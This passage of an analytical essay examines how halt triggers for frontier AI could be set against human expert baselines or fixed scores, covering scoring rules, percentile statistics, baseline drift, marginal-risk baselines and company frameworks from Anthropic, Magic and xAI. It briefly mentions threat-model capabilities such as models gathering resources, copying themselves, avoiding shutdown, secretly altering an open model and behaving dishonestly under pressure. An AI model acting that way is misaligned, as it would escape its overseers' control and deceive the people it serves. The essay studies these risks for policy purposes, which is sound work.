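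Humans and the model could also be compared on equal budgets instead of equal computing time. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt, so with an equal budget the model could make many more attempts or spend much longer thinking.

### Why did the virologists score only 22%?

The scoring rule is probably part of the reason. In a later report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio explains that its multiple-response tests require the test-taker to select every correct answer, so someone who finds two out of three gets nothing for that question.

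Suppose a question contains five statements and the test-taker must judge every one correctly. A person who is right about each statement 74% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). Someone who is right 85% of the time gets 44% (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). Under this rule, an 11-point improvement in judging single statements doubles the score, so scores of 22% and 44% don't mean that one test-taker knows twice as much as the other.

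SecureBio's explanation for the results is that each correct answer in the key is the approach a few virologists agreed was right. Individual virologists were worse than SecureBio expected at identifying this consensus, and the leading models were surprisingly good at it. SecureBio suggests that the models have absorbed scattered advice from papers, patents and online forums, and so reproduce something like the opinion of a crowd.

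In a laboratory, a researcher whose experiment has failed shows pictures of the cells to several colleagues, each of whom may have spent years on a particular technique. The virology test's 22.1% baseline instead measures experts working alone, on problems that reviewers selected partly for being hard to look up. A group of virologists would presumably do much better, and a state weapons programme would employ a group. Beating the individual baseline is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached Karnofsky's tripwire for advanced weapons, which refers to a well-resourced team.

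The answer key may also sometimes be wrong, in which case a model loses marks for a correct answer. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and began to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

"Expert level" depends on the test as much as on the people. AI Frontiers gives expert averages for three other biology tests: 38% on BioLP-bench, 60% on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and 79% on ProtocolQA. The ProtocolQA average is more than three times that of SecureBio's virologists, but this doesn't mean ProtocolQA's experts were three times as good. An expert score from one of these tests therefore can't be used as the baseline for another.

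The test can still be a useful warning even if experts score low on it. But SecureBio notes that it doesn't measure how hazardous a model is, because it covers standard techniques that scientists use every day for beneficial research. Finding out whether a model's answers help a novice do lab work requires laboratory trials.

### Mean, percentile or best expert?

In the system card for its o1 model, OpenAI reported two expert baselines for the same multiple-choice test. The median expert scored 57%, and the experts' consensus scored 80%. Every model in the comparison beat the median, but none beat the consensus. Two sides in a dispute could therefore truthfully give opposite answers about whether the models were above expert level, depending on which baseline each used.

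For another comparison in that card, OpenAI asked 46 biology experts to judge models' answers against human ones. It drew each human answer at random from the three that had scored best in an earlier round, in which experts had internet access. This baseline is demanding because a model's ordinary output has to compete with the best human answers.

OpenAI has also used a high percentile, the 80th, for a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols that 12 experts with PhDs had taken. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses the 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. With 12 people, the 80th percentile normally falls between the third-best and fourth-best scores, so the threshold depended largely on those two scores.

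A high percentile reduces the chance of calling a model expert when it has only matched the weaker members of the group, but most real experts fall below it by definition. AI Frontiers criticizes companies for beginning to set thresholds so high that actual virologists, who are skilled enough to cause significant harm, might not count as concerning enough. This objection seems strong when the concern is weapons advice, since a model needn't match the top fifth of virologists to guide a novice. A high percentile is easier to justify for AI research, where progress may depend more on exceptional researchers than on typical ones.

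Jaffe and Sherburn go further and take the best human attempt on each task. This guards against an expert performing unusually badly, but the best attempt tends to improve as more people take part, even if the additional people are no better. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) above the mean. The best of three is 0.85 above it, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of forty 2.16. With a standard deviation of 10 points, testing forty experts instead of three would raise the expected mark by 13 points, so a government that wanted to delay a halt could do so by recruiting more experts.

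The best score can also come from someone who answered only a few questions. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 on World Class Biology, a set of 96 questions about very rare expert knowledge. The model outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. If a halt trigger had required the model to beat every expert, those two answers would have kept it from firing.

None of these statistics show whether forecasters can tell which of their predictions are likely to be right. Sehwag and colleagues tested this by asking people and models to rate how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts were right about 80% of the time on the questions they rated most predictable and about 5% of the time on those they rated least predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. So even if an expert and a model had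 the same average accuracy, only the expert could tell a colleague which predictions to trust when deciding which experiment to run next.

### How precise is the result?

Even with the statistic settled, a different group of experts would have produced a slightly different figure. For a mean, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of experts)

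Suppose the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 40 experts, the standard error is 10 ÷ √40, or about 1.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly two standard errors either side of the average, or about ±3 points. With ten experts, the standard error is 3.2 points. The multiplier also rises from 2.0 to about 2.3, because the standard deviation is estimated less reliably from so few scores. The interval is then about ±7 points. If ten experts average 40%, the experts' true average could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 47%, so a model that scores 45% may not have beaten it.

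The standard deviation could easily be larger than 10 points. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example of a report in which 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 20 points.

Estimates of high percentiles are less precise than estimates of means. Every expert's score contributes to the mean, and high and low scores partly cancel out. The 80th percentile depends mainly on the few experts who score near it. Fewer people score towards the top of a bell curve than in the middle, so the gaps between their scores are wider. A standard large-sample formula gives the following standard errors, again assuming a standard deviation of 10 points.

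| Statistic | 12 experts | 40 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Median | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 80th percentile | 4.1 points | 2.3 points |
| 95th percentile | 6.1 points | 3.3 points |

The percentile figures for 12 experts are rough, and the 95th percentile of 12 people is little more than the best score. Still, the pattern is clear enough to show that testers need about twice as many experts to estimate the 80th percentile as precisely as the mean.

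Luck adds a further problem when each expert answers only a few questions. If every virologist in a group had a 22% chance of getting any question right, and each answered 20 questions, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 9 points by chance. The 80th percentile would be around 30%, even though they are all equally good. Giving each person more questions would lower the 80th percentile towards 22%, and a threshold based on it would fall too.

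On *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3 compared with the best human attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also have multipliers above 1, at 1.6 and 1.7, but their intervals include 1, which would mean parity with the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated these intervals by resampling the tasks and the models' runs while keeping the best human attempt on each task fixed. The intervals therefore don't include how much the result would have changed if two or three different people had attempted a task.

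Testing more experts does not correct for recruiting the wrong ones. If they all come from one research group, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that group's performance.

### What does the STREAM standard ask for?

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a standard for how companies should report tests of dangerous capabilities, after finding that companies' reports often left out basic details. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, and a company can earn full, half or no credit for each. The criteria cover reporting, so a badly designed test can still earn full credit if the report describes it properly.

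Three of the criteria apply when there is a human baseline. The company should report how many people took the test, what their qualifications and fields were, and how it recruited them, including anything likely to bias the sample. It should give their scores with a measure of uncertainty, explain its choice of statistic, and disclose any differences between the human test and the model's. It should also report how much time people had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also say how it motivated them and how long they actually spent on a typical question.

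The company's own report on the model has to include all of this, even if somebody else ran the baseline. SecureBio's short account of the Virology Capabilities Test explains how test-takers were recruited and how questions were matched to their specialities, but it doesn't give the number of test-takers, their pay, their time limit or the uncertainty in their average score. A company that relied on the test would have to supply those details itself.

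STREAM allows a company to omit a human baseline if recruiting people would be illegal or too expensive, or if earlier models already score far above the experts. The company must then explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such as asking a panel of biosecurity experts to agree on which scores would be worrying. It can also compare the score with those of other models, but McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, the same weakness that "other means" had in Google's early threshold. They argue that human performance is a steadier reference point than the latest AI results.

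They also want companies to state which scores would indicate a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before or after running the test. Two rival states would need to require that the scores be chosen beforehand, because an evaluator who knew that a model had scored 70% on OpenAI's multiple-choice test could choose the median of 57% to trigger a halt, or the consensus of 80% to avoid one.

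## How does a human baseline change over time?

A baseline score chosen beforehand may no longer match the experts' average when they are measured again, even if the test is the same. This baseline drift can happen because what the experts can do has changed, or because the comparison group includes different people. A higher baseline makes a human-relative trigger fire later, and a lower one makes it fire sooner.

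AI probably causes much of the drift in the groups that drafters care about, such as virologists and engineers. These experts can learn from AI systems or let their own skills lapse. They may refuse to work without AI, and AI can change what their jobs involve.

### People learn from AI

Go is the best-documented case of experts improving, because players record every move and a machine overtook them at a known time. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, and by 2017 there were other superhuman programs.

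*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the program's preferred move. The closer the two estimates, the better the human decision. By this measure, professional play improved little for 66 years, then sharply after 2016–2017. The analysis controlled for who was playing, so stronger newcomers replacing weaker veterans don't fully explain the improvement.

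The players' baseline seems to have risen on new positions as well as familiar ones, which memorising the program's openings would not explain. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's choice, and those moves improved too. Play between moves 21 and 50 also improved, although 99% of openings are unlike any earlier game by move 21. Players responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line. They also became better at experimenting. Moves that took a game into a new sequence used to score 0.61 points below other moves on the quality index, but the gap later fell to 0.09.

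Professional Go players may have started to change their style earlier. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fate of one part of the board depended on the others in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008 as better Go programs appeared, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Tension doesn't measure skill, and Shin and colleagues found little improvement in decisions before 2016. But the early rise suggests that experts can start to adapt while machines are weaker than they are, before a human-relative trigger has fired.

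This kind of learning delays the trigger. Banning AI tools during the baseline test wouldn't prevent the delay, because the Go players had become better at choosing moves on their own. In Go, this hardly affects who is ahead, since the programs are so much stronger. In a field where a model leads the experts by three or four points, a similar improvement could put the experts back ahead.

### People come to rely on AI

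Skills can also decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors who had used AI performed worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues published that study, on colonoscopy, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and some clinics use software that highlights suspicious spots on the screen.

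One study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI software in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). An AI system that found adenomas in 25% of similar patients would have been worse than the endoscopists in the first period and better in the second. A halt trigger that fires when AI outperforms human experts therefore fires sooner if the experts lose skill.

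The evidence that AI caused the fall is weak. Nobody randomly assigned the endoscopists to use the software, and the season, the mix of patients or some other trend could explain the change, according to the review. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their observational design, according to the science news site Scimex.

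Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
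| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced group did better with the software. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last phases, so Pedersen and colleagues found no sign of lasting improvement or deskilling.

The trial was too small to rule out an effect similar to the Polish one, so it doesn't refute that result. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The low end of that interval would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. In the inexperienced group, three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

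The Go and Polish results may differ because the Go players studied the programs between games, whereas the endoscopists had help while they worked, but two occupations are not much evidence. Virologists and engineers can use models in both ways, so it is hard to predict whether their unaided scores will rise or fall.

### People refuse to work without AI

Even if people's unaided skill stayed the same, testers would still need people willing to work unaided. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had trouble finding them for an experiment on software developers (METR, 2026).

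In METR's first study, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second study that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

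METR regards these results as unreliable and is changing the study's design. It says the main reason is that developers were unwilling to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it thinks contributed, and the study can't show how many developers would have stayed at the old rate.

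One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take 2 hours with or without AI. Together, the ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the long task, the measured saving is zero, and a trigger based on uplift would fire later than it should, or not at all.

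The effect on a direct comparison between experts and a model is less clear. The people still willing to take a test without AI might be unusually good at working that way, which would raise the baseline. They might equally have kept up less with their field, which would lower it. METR is considering shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks, which would make it harder for participants to select themselves out.

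Others may agree to work without AI and then use it anyway. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid online workers to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. Experts with a professional reputation may be less likely to do this than anonymous workers on small fees. But a test that allows internet access, as SecureBio's did, gives them the opportunity to use AI unless someone is watching.

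Suppose experts would average 30% unaided, a public model scores 50%, and 40% of the experts secretly submit its answers. The measured average is then 38% (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50). A new model that scores 35% has beaten the unaided experts but scores below the measured baseline. Secret use of a model that is better than the experts therefore makes a trigger fire later. It also means that the new model is partly being compared with another AI system.

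### The job changes

Triggers that compare a system with a worker have a further problem, because the work changes. Anthropic's former threshold for AI research referred to an entry-level researcher, and a treaty might refer to an entry-level engineer. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and writing code is only part of an engineer's job, but a junior engineer there presumably spends much less time writing code by hand than in 2024, and more time telling models what to write and checking the result.

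A system that can write and test small pieces of software might count as doing an entry-level engineer's job as it was in 2024, but not as it is in 2026, because the engineer now mostly supervises such systems. Each time AI takes over a task, employers can stop giving that task to junior staff, which leaves them the work that the system can't yet do well or that people don't yet trust it to do. A trigger that requires the system to do the whole current job might therefore not fire until the job has disappeared and there is nobody left to compare the system with.

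METR saw a smaller version of this when some developers said that they attempted different kinds of tasks with AI agents, choosing ones that suited the AI. So two groups of engineers a year apart might differ in what they practise as well as in skill.

The people in entry-level jobs may also change. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they did not find widespread displacement of workers overall. If employers hire fewer juniors and choose only the strongest candidates, entry-level workers will be more able than before, and a trigger based on them will fire later.

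The rival explanation for the gap is that interest rates rose steeply from 2022, while technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Software jobs are both highly exposed to AI and sensitive to borrowing costs, so employment among young programmers could have fallen even without AI. In the first version of their study, in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which removes shocks that affect everyone there equally. But a firm that is short of money might still cut junior hiring first. Which explanation is right matters little for the baseline, because the people in entry-level jobs would change in either case.

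### When the baseline is other AI systems

Developers that compare a new model with existing AI systems use the term "marginal risk" for the difference between the risk with the new model and the risk in some baseline situation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several baselines in use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models.

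Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a "pre-AI" baseline, such as a world with only 2023 technology, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used. They also warn that, with a post-AI baseline, small increases in risk can add up to an unacceptable total. This warning also applies to Google's old "other means" wording.

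Suppose a trigger fires when a model raises novices' chance of completing a dangerous task by at least 5 percentage points. Novices start with a 2% chance, and each new model adds 3 points.

| Model | Novices' success | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 8% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third | 11% | 3 points | 9 points |
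| Sixth | 20% | 3 points | 18 points |

The trigger fires at the second model if the baseline is pre-AI, but if the baseline is the previous model, it still hasn't fired by the sixth, when a novice is ten times as likely to succeed as at the start. With the previous model as the baseline, a developer could also avoid the trigger by releasing models more often, so that each one added less.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that most of the company frameworks they examined compared new models with the current state of the art instead of with people or non-AI tools. They argue that this risks treating growing potential for harm as acceptable progress, and gradually normalises risks that ought to be intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparisons with standard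 tools such as internet search, but not with every available model, because models that lack sufficient safeguards are already widespread.

Developers still have a serious case for using marginal risk, because restricting a model that adds nothing to what people can already do won't prevent much harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, thresholds should usually refer to the increase in risk that AI causes, since much of the total has other causes. It also cautions that the baseline is often unclear.

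The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the choice between a fixed standard and marginal assessments as a dilemma for developers in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A standard fixed at 2023 is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful company while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it doesn't account for threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI. Marginal assessments can respond to such changes, but they allow what the Forum calls "risk creep". The Forum regards the question as unresolved.

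Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI could relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer had released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. It would also have to judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, doubt that companies can meet conditions like these. A company may struggle to establish what its own model can do, and it has to judge a rival's from outside. A second unsafe model can also add risk even if it is no more capable than the first, because a terrorist may not have known about the first or may get further by using both. They note that an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards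 because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Much of the developers' case concerns what one company should do when others won't stop. That argument loses most of its force if a halt binds both rivals, because neither would be restraining itself alone. The Forum says a fixed standard may be unsustainable "in the absence of industry-wide or international standards", and a halt agreement would be such a standard. The point about a changing world still holds, however. If laboratory equipment became much easier to use, a model with the same skills might become more dangerous, and a threshold fixed years earlier would not account for the change.

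### What courts have done with an ageing baseline

American courts have had to decide whether to correct IQ scores for an old human baseline, and the answer can determine whether a prisoner may be executed. An IQ score compares a person with a sample of the population. The test's publisher sets the sample's average at 100, and a score of 70 is two standard deviations below that. But average performance rises by about 3 points a decade, a pattern called the Flynn effect. A person who takes a test normed 20 years ago is compared with the population of that time, so the score is about 6 points higher than it would be against people today.

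In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability and left the states to decide how to identify them. States commonly look for an IQ of around 70 or below and evidence of difficulty in everyday life. A defendant who scores 73 on 20-year-old norms would score about 67 on current ones (73 − 20 years × 0.3 points per year), which moves him from above 70 to below it.

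Courts have disagreed about which calculation to use. In *Walker v. True* (2005), a federal appeals court told the lower court to consider a prisoner's evidence about the Flynn effect. The same year, in *Bowling v. Commonwealth*, Kentucky's highest court declined to adjust scores because the state's legislature had set a limit of 70 in law without providing for any correction. The Supreme Court later ruled out rigid use of such a limit in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), but it did so because of measurement error, which is a separate problem from old norms.

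Drafters could avoid this argument by stating in the halt trigger whose performance the score refers to, in which year, and whether anyone may correct it later. They shouldn't simply copy the IQ correction. Intellectual disability is defined partly by comparison with one's contemporaries, so updating old norms makes sense. That reason doesn't apply to a weapons threshold based on virologists' performance, so drafters may want to keep an old baseline.

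A formula for adjusting the baseline would also be hard to find. Subtracting 0.3 points a year from IQ scores is defensible because the scores rose fairly steadily over decades. But professional Go players improved little for 66 years and then improved quickly, so nobody in 2015 could have calculated the right adjustment for 2020.

### What would a date fix?

Fixing a human baseline to a year, as Karnofsky and Anthropic did with 2023 in some of their thresholds, prevents some kinds of drift but not others.

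| Source of drift | When the trigger fires | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts learn from AI | later | yes |
| Experts lose skill | sooner | yes |
| People refuse to work without AI | later for uplift, unclear for direct comparison | only for results already collected |
| Test-takers secretly use a better model | later | only for results already collected |
| The job changes | later | only if the parties also record its tasks |
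| Existing AI systems improve | later | yes |

The main limitation is that testers can't go back in time to collect more data. If the questions leak in 2028 and the parties need a new test, they can't recruit virologists as they were in 2023. They can recruit the same people and forbid them to use AI, but those people will have had five more years to learn from it or come to rely on it. An uplift experiment whose control group is supposed to have only 2023 tools has the same problem, because participants will keep what they learned from newer tools even after testers take those tools away.

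Pinning the baseline to a date also preserves any flaws in the original sample. If the sample was too small to give a precise average, recruiting more people years later wouldn't help, because they would come from a different population. The parties would have to recruit enough suitable people before the chosen date passed. It is already too late to do this for 2023, so a treaty drafted now would have to use whatever 2023 measurements exist or choose a later year, when the experts had already been working with AI.

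## How is a fixed score set, and does it stay fixed?

A fixed score removes the need to find and test the experts again, but drafters still have to choose the number. They can copy it from a human result, ask judges what a barely dangerous system would score, or work backwards from the amount of risk they will accept. Several AI companies have published commitments with fixed scores, and Anthropic gave up the earliest after thirteen months. Even if the number stays the same, a change to the questions, the software or the budget can alter which systems reach it.

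### Copying a human result

The easiest way to set a fixed score is to test some people once and write their score into the agreement. OpenAI's 36.4% mark for troubleshooting laboratory protocols came from this method. It assumes that danger begins at roughly those people's level of performance, and the fixed score keeps any sampling error in the original baseline.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, also sets a fixed threshold, but in working time instead of a test score. The author assumes that a good researcher without AI needs about two months to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, will accept. Training would halt once models could complete tasks of that length with a 50% success rate, as measured by METR. The author admits that two months is somewhat arbitrary and may be too permissive.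 The threshold would also be hard to measure, because METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and two months of full-time work is about twenty times that.

### Asking judges

Professional examiners often use a method that William Angoff described in 1971. Judges picture a candidate who only just deserves to pass. They estimate the chance that this candidate would get each question right, and the pass mark is the sum of those estimates. For a halt trigger, the judges would picture a system that is only just dangerous, such as one whose advice gives a novice Karnofsky's 10% chance of making a weapon.

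Here are three judges' invented estimates for a four-question test.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

On average, the judges estimate that the barely dangerous system would get 2 of the 4 questions right, so the cut score is 50%. Judge A alone would have set it at 62.5%, and Judge C at 37.5%. A government that wanted to keep training would therefore prefer a panel of judges like A, who expect a lot from a system before they consider it dangerous.

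The method assumes that the judges know what a borderline candidate is like. People who set nursing exams have probably supervised nurses who barely coped, but nobody has worked with an AI system they knew was barely dangerous. A model may also answer an obscure question about a rare technique but miss something any technician would know, so estimates based on experience with people could be badly wrong. The judges' estimates would be more reliable if laboratory trials with novices had already identified a model close to the border.

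### Working backwards from risk

Stelling and colleagues want companies to first state the most risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. A company would then model how that harm could happen and derive its thresholds from the model, with a safety margin. A company that never states a tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine it.

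*Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an example of a stated risk tolerance in which AI adds no more than 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a biological catastrophe. Converting this tolerance into a test score requires several more numbers, and the ones below are invented.

Suppose the 0.01 points are a yearly limit, two novices a year make a serious attempt with the model's help, and one in every hundred working weapons leads to a catastrophe. To stay within the limit, the model can add at most 0.5 percentage points to each novice's chance of success, because 2 × 0.5% × 1/100 = 0.01%. If laboratory trials show that a model scoring 40% on the test adds 0.2 points and a model scoring 60% adds 0.8 points, a straight line between them puts the cut score at 50%, where the model adds 0.5 points.

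If there were twenty attempts a year instead of two, the model could add only 0.05 points to each, and the same line would put the cut score at 35%. So a tenfold disagreement about the number of attempts moves the cut score by only 15 points. But the straight line is a guess from two trials, and each trial would need many thousands of participants to detect a difference of less than one percentage point.

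Of the three methods, only this one provides a reason for where the mark is set, but it is also the one companies seem least able to carry out. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies and calculated that a company adopting the best practice found at any of them would still score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of their four areas.

### Anthropic's 50% of tasks

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a fixed score because Anthropic was worried about models that could gather resources, copy themselves and avoid being shut down. It would treat a model as showing early signs of these abilities if the model passed at least 50% of a set of tasks, each of which would take a competent but not world-class expert roughly 2 to 8 hours. The score didn't come purely from any of the methods above. Anthropic chose 50% as a cautious figure and gave little other explanation.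 IAPS objected that such a boundary is difficult to translate into a level of risk to society.

A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that developers could easily improve on a 10% success rate. Each attempt could cost up to roughly $1,000, about what an expert would charge for eight hours. The policy listed five tasks as placeholders, including adding a feature to a widely used programming library and secretly altering how an open model behaves. A model had to pass at least three of the five to meet the "at least 50%" threshold.

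Anthropic's first policy promised a pause if a model met the threshold before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic planned to test whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had quadrupled. It tried to set the threshold so that a truly dangerous model would need about six times the effective compute of one that just met it. Effective compute could then grow fourfold between tests and stay within that sixfold margin.

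During the pause, Anthropic would examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, and the model wasn't close to dangerous, the company would write new tests, update the policy with its board's approval, and resume training. This is reasonable for a company still learning what its tests mean, but a rival government would hardly accept it, because it lets the developer replace a test that its own model has just passed.

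In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that could do "a wide range" of software tasks lasting 2 to 8 hours would prompt further testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic kept the human working times but dropped the 50% figure. It had concluded that these capabilities, at the level it first chose, didn't call for the stricter safeguards.

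Anthropic also stopped specifying tests in advance. Preset tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and the company's most accurate tests changed too often for the board to practically approve them beforehand. Anthropic would instead have to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It also dropped the margin of six, because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large a margin should be.

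The July 2026 policy continues this shift from preset scores to arguments for safety, though Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Preset scores would have their own drawback in a treaty, because two rivals that had committed to a score of 50% would have to agree that it was wrong before dropping it, probably when one of them had a model just above it.

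### Magic and xAI

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers, tied its 2024 policy to a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming contest problems. If a model reached that score, Magic would have had to prepare a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities before going much further, but it wouldn't have had to stop training outright.

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a draft policy for companies whose models are well behind the leaders, uses benchmarks in a similar way. A model below a "General Capability Threshold" counts as behind the frontier, which is one of the conditions for treating it as safe to develop and release with only light testing. Benchmarks suit this purpose because a model that does poorly on general tests probably isn't dangerous in some specific way. But quite ordinary models would now reach a score chosen to mark the frontier in 2024.

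LiveCodeBench is also difficult to use as a reference point because its set of questions changes. It keeps adding recent contest problems so that models can't have seen them in training. A treaty that sets a threshold of "50% on LiveCodeBench" would therefore need to specify which months' problems count.

In August 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a *Risk Management Framework* with two numerical limits (xAI, 2025). A model would be acceptable for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether pressure makes a model contradict the beliefs it otherwise states.

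Both limits concern what a model tends to do. In a later December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) separates a model's potential for abuse and its worrying tendencies, such as deceiving the user, from its dual-use capabilities, such as offensive hacking. The answer rate falls under potential for abuse, and dishonesty falls under worrying tendencies. A developer can lower either rate by training the model to refuse or to be more honest, without removing any dangerous knowledge. A highly capable model could therefore satisfy both limits, so they could serve as conditions for release but are poor substitutes for a halt trigger.

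xAI soon had to apply the dishonesty limit to Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. It said that the model's MASK results didn't pose serious concerns, since it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Another LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, pointed out that the limit made no exception for coding models. It added that xAI hadn't said whether the model met the 1-in-20 limit, and that both limits were nearly meaningless as evidence of safety anyway. The first complaint is the one that bears on treaties. The number was perfectly clear, and the developer still found room to argue about which systems it covered.

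The August 2025 framework is no longer current. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, still reports how often the model answers harmful queries, and reports that it refuses almost all of them in chat. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) says it expects significant changes as its models' capabilities expand. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments in such revisions without clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell a retreat from a sensible correction without a log of the changes and the reasons for them.

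### Same model, same day, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context during long sessions.

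Astra would have met a halt trigger set at 80% on ARC-AGI-3 under one harness and missed it by 17 points under the other, though neither score is a mistake. The foundation uses the Standard result to compare models, which is fair to developers who haven't built such features. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a commentary from the consultancy Forrester, also discounts the higher result somewhat because Astra needed a special harness and lost what it had learned at the end of each run.

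The higher score seems more relevant for a halt trigger, though. The aim is to find out what someone could do with the system, and anyone with access to OpenAI's features could use them too.

### Tries and money

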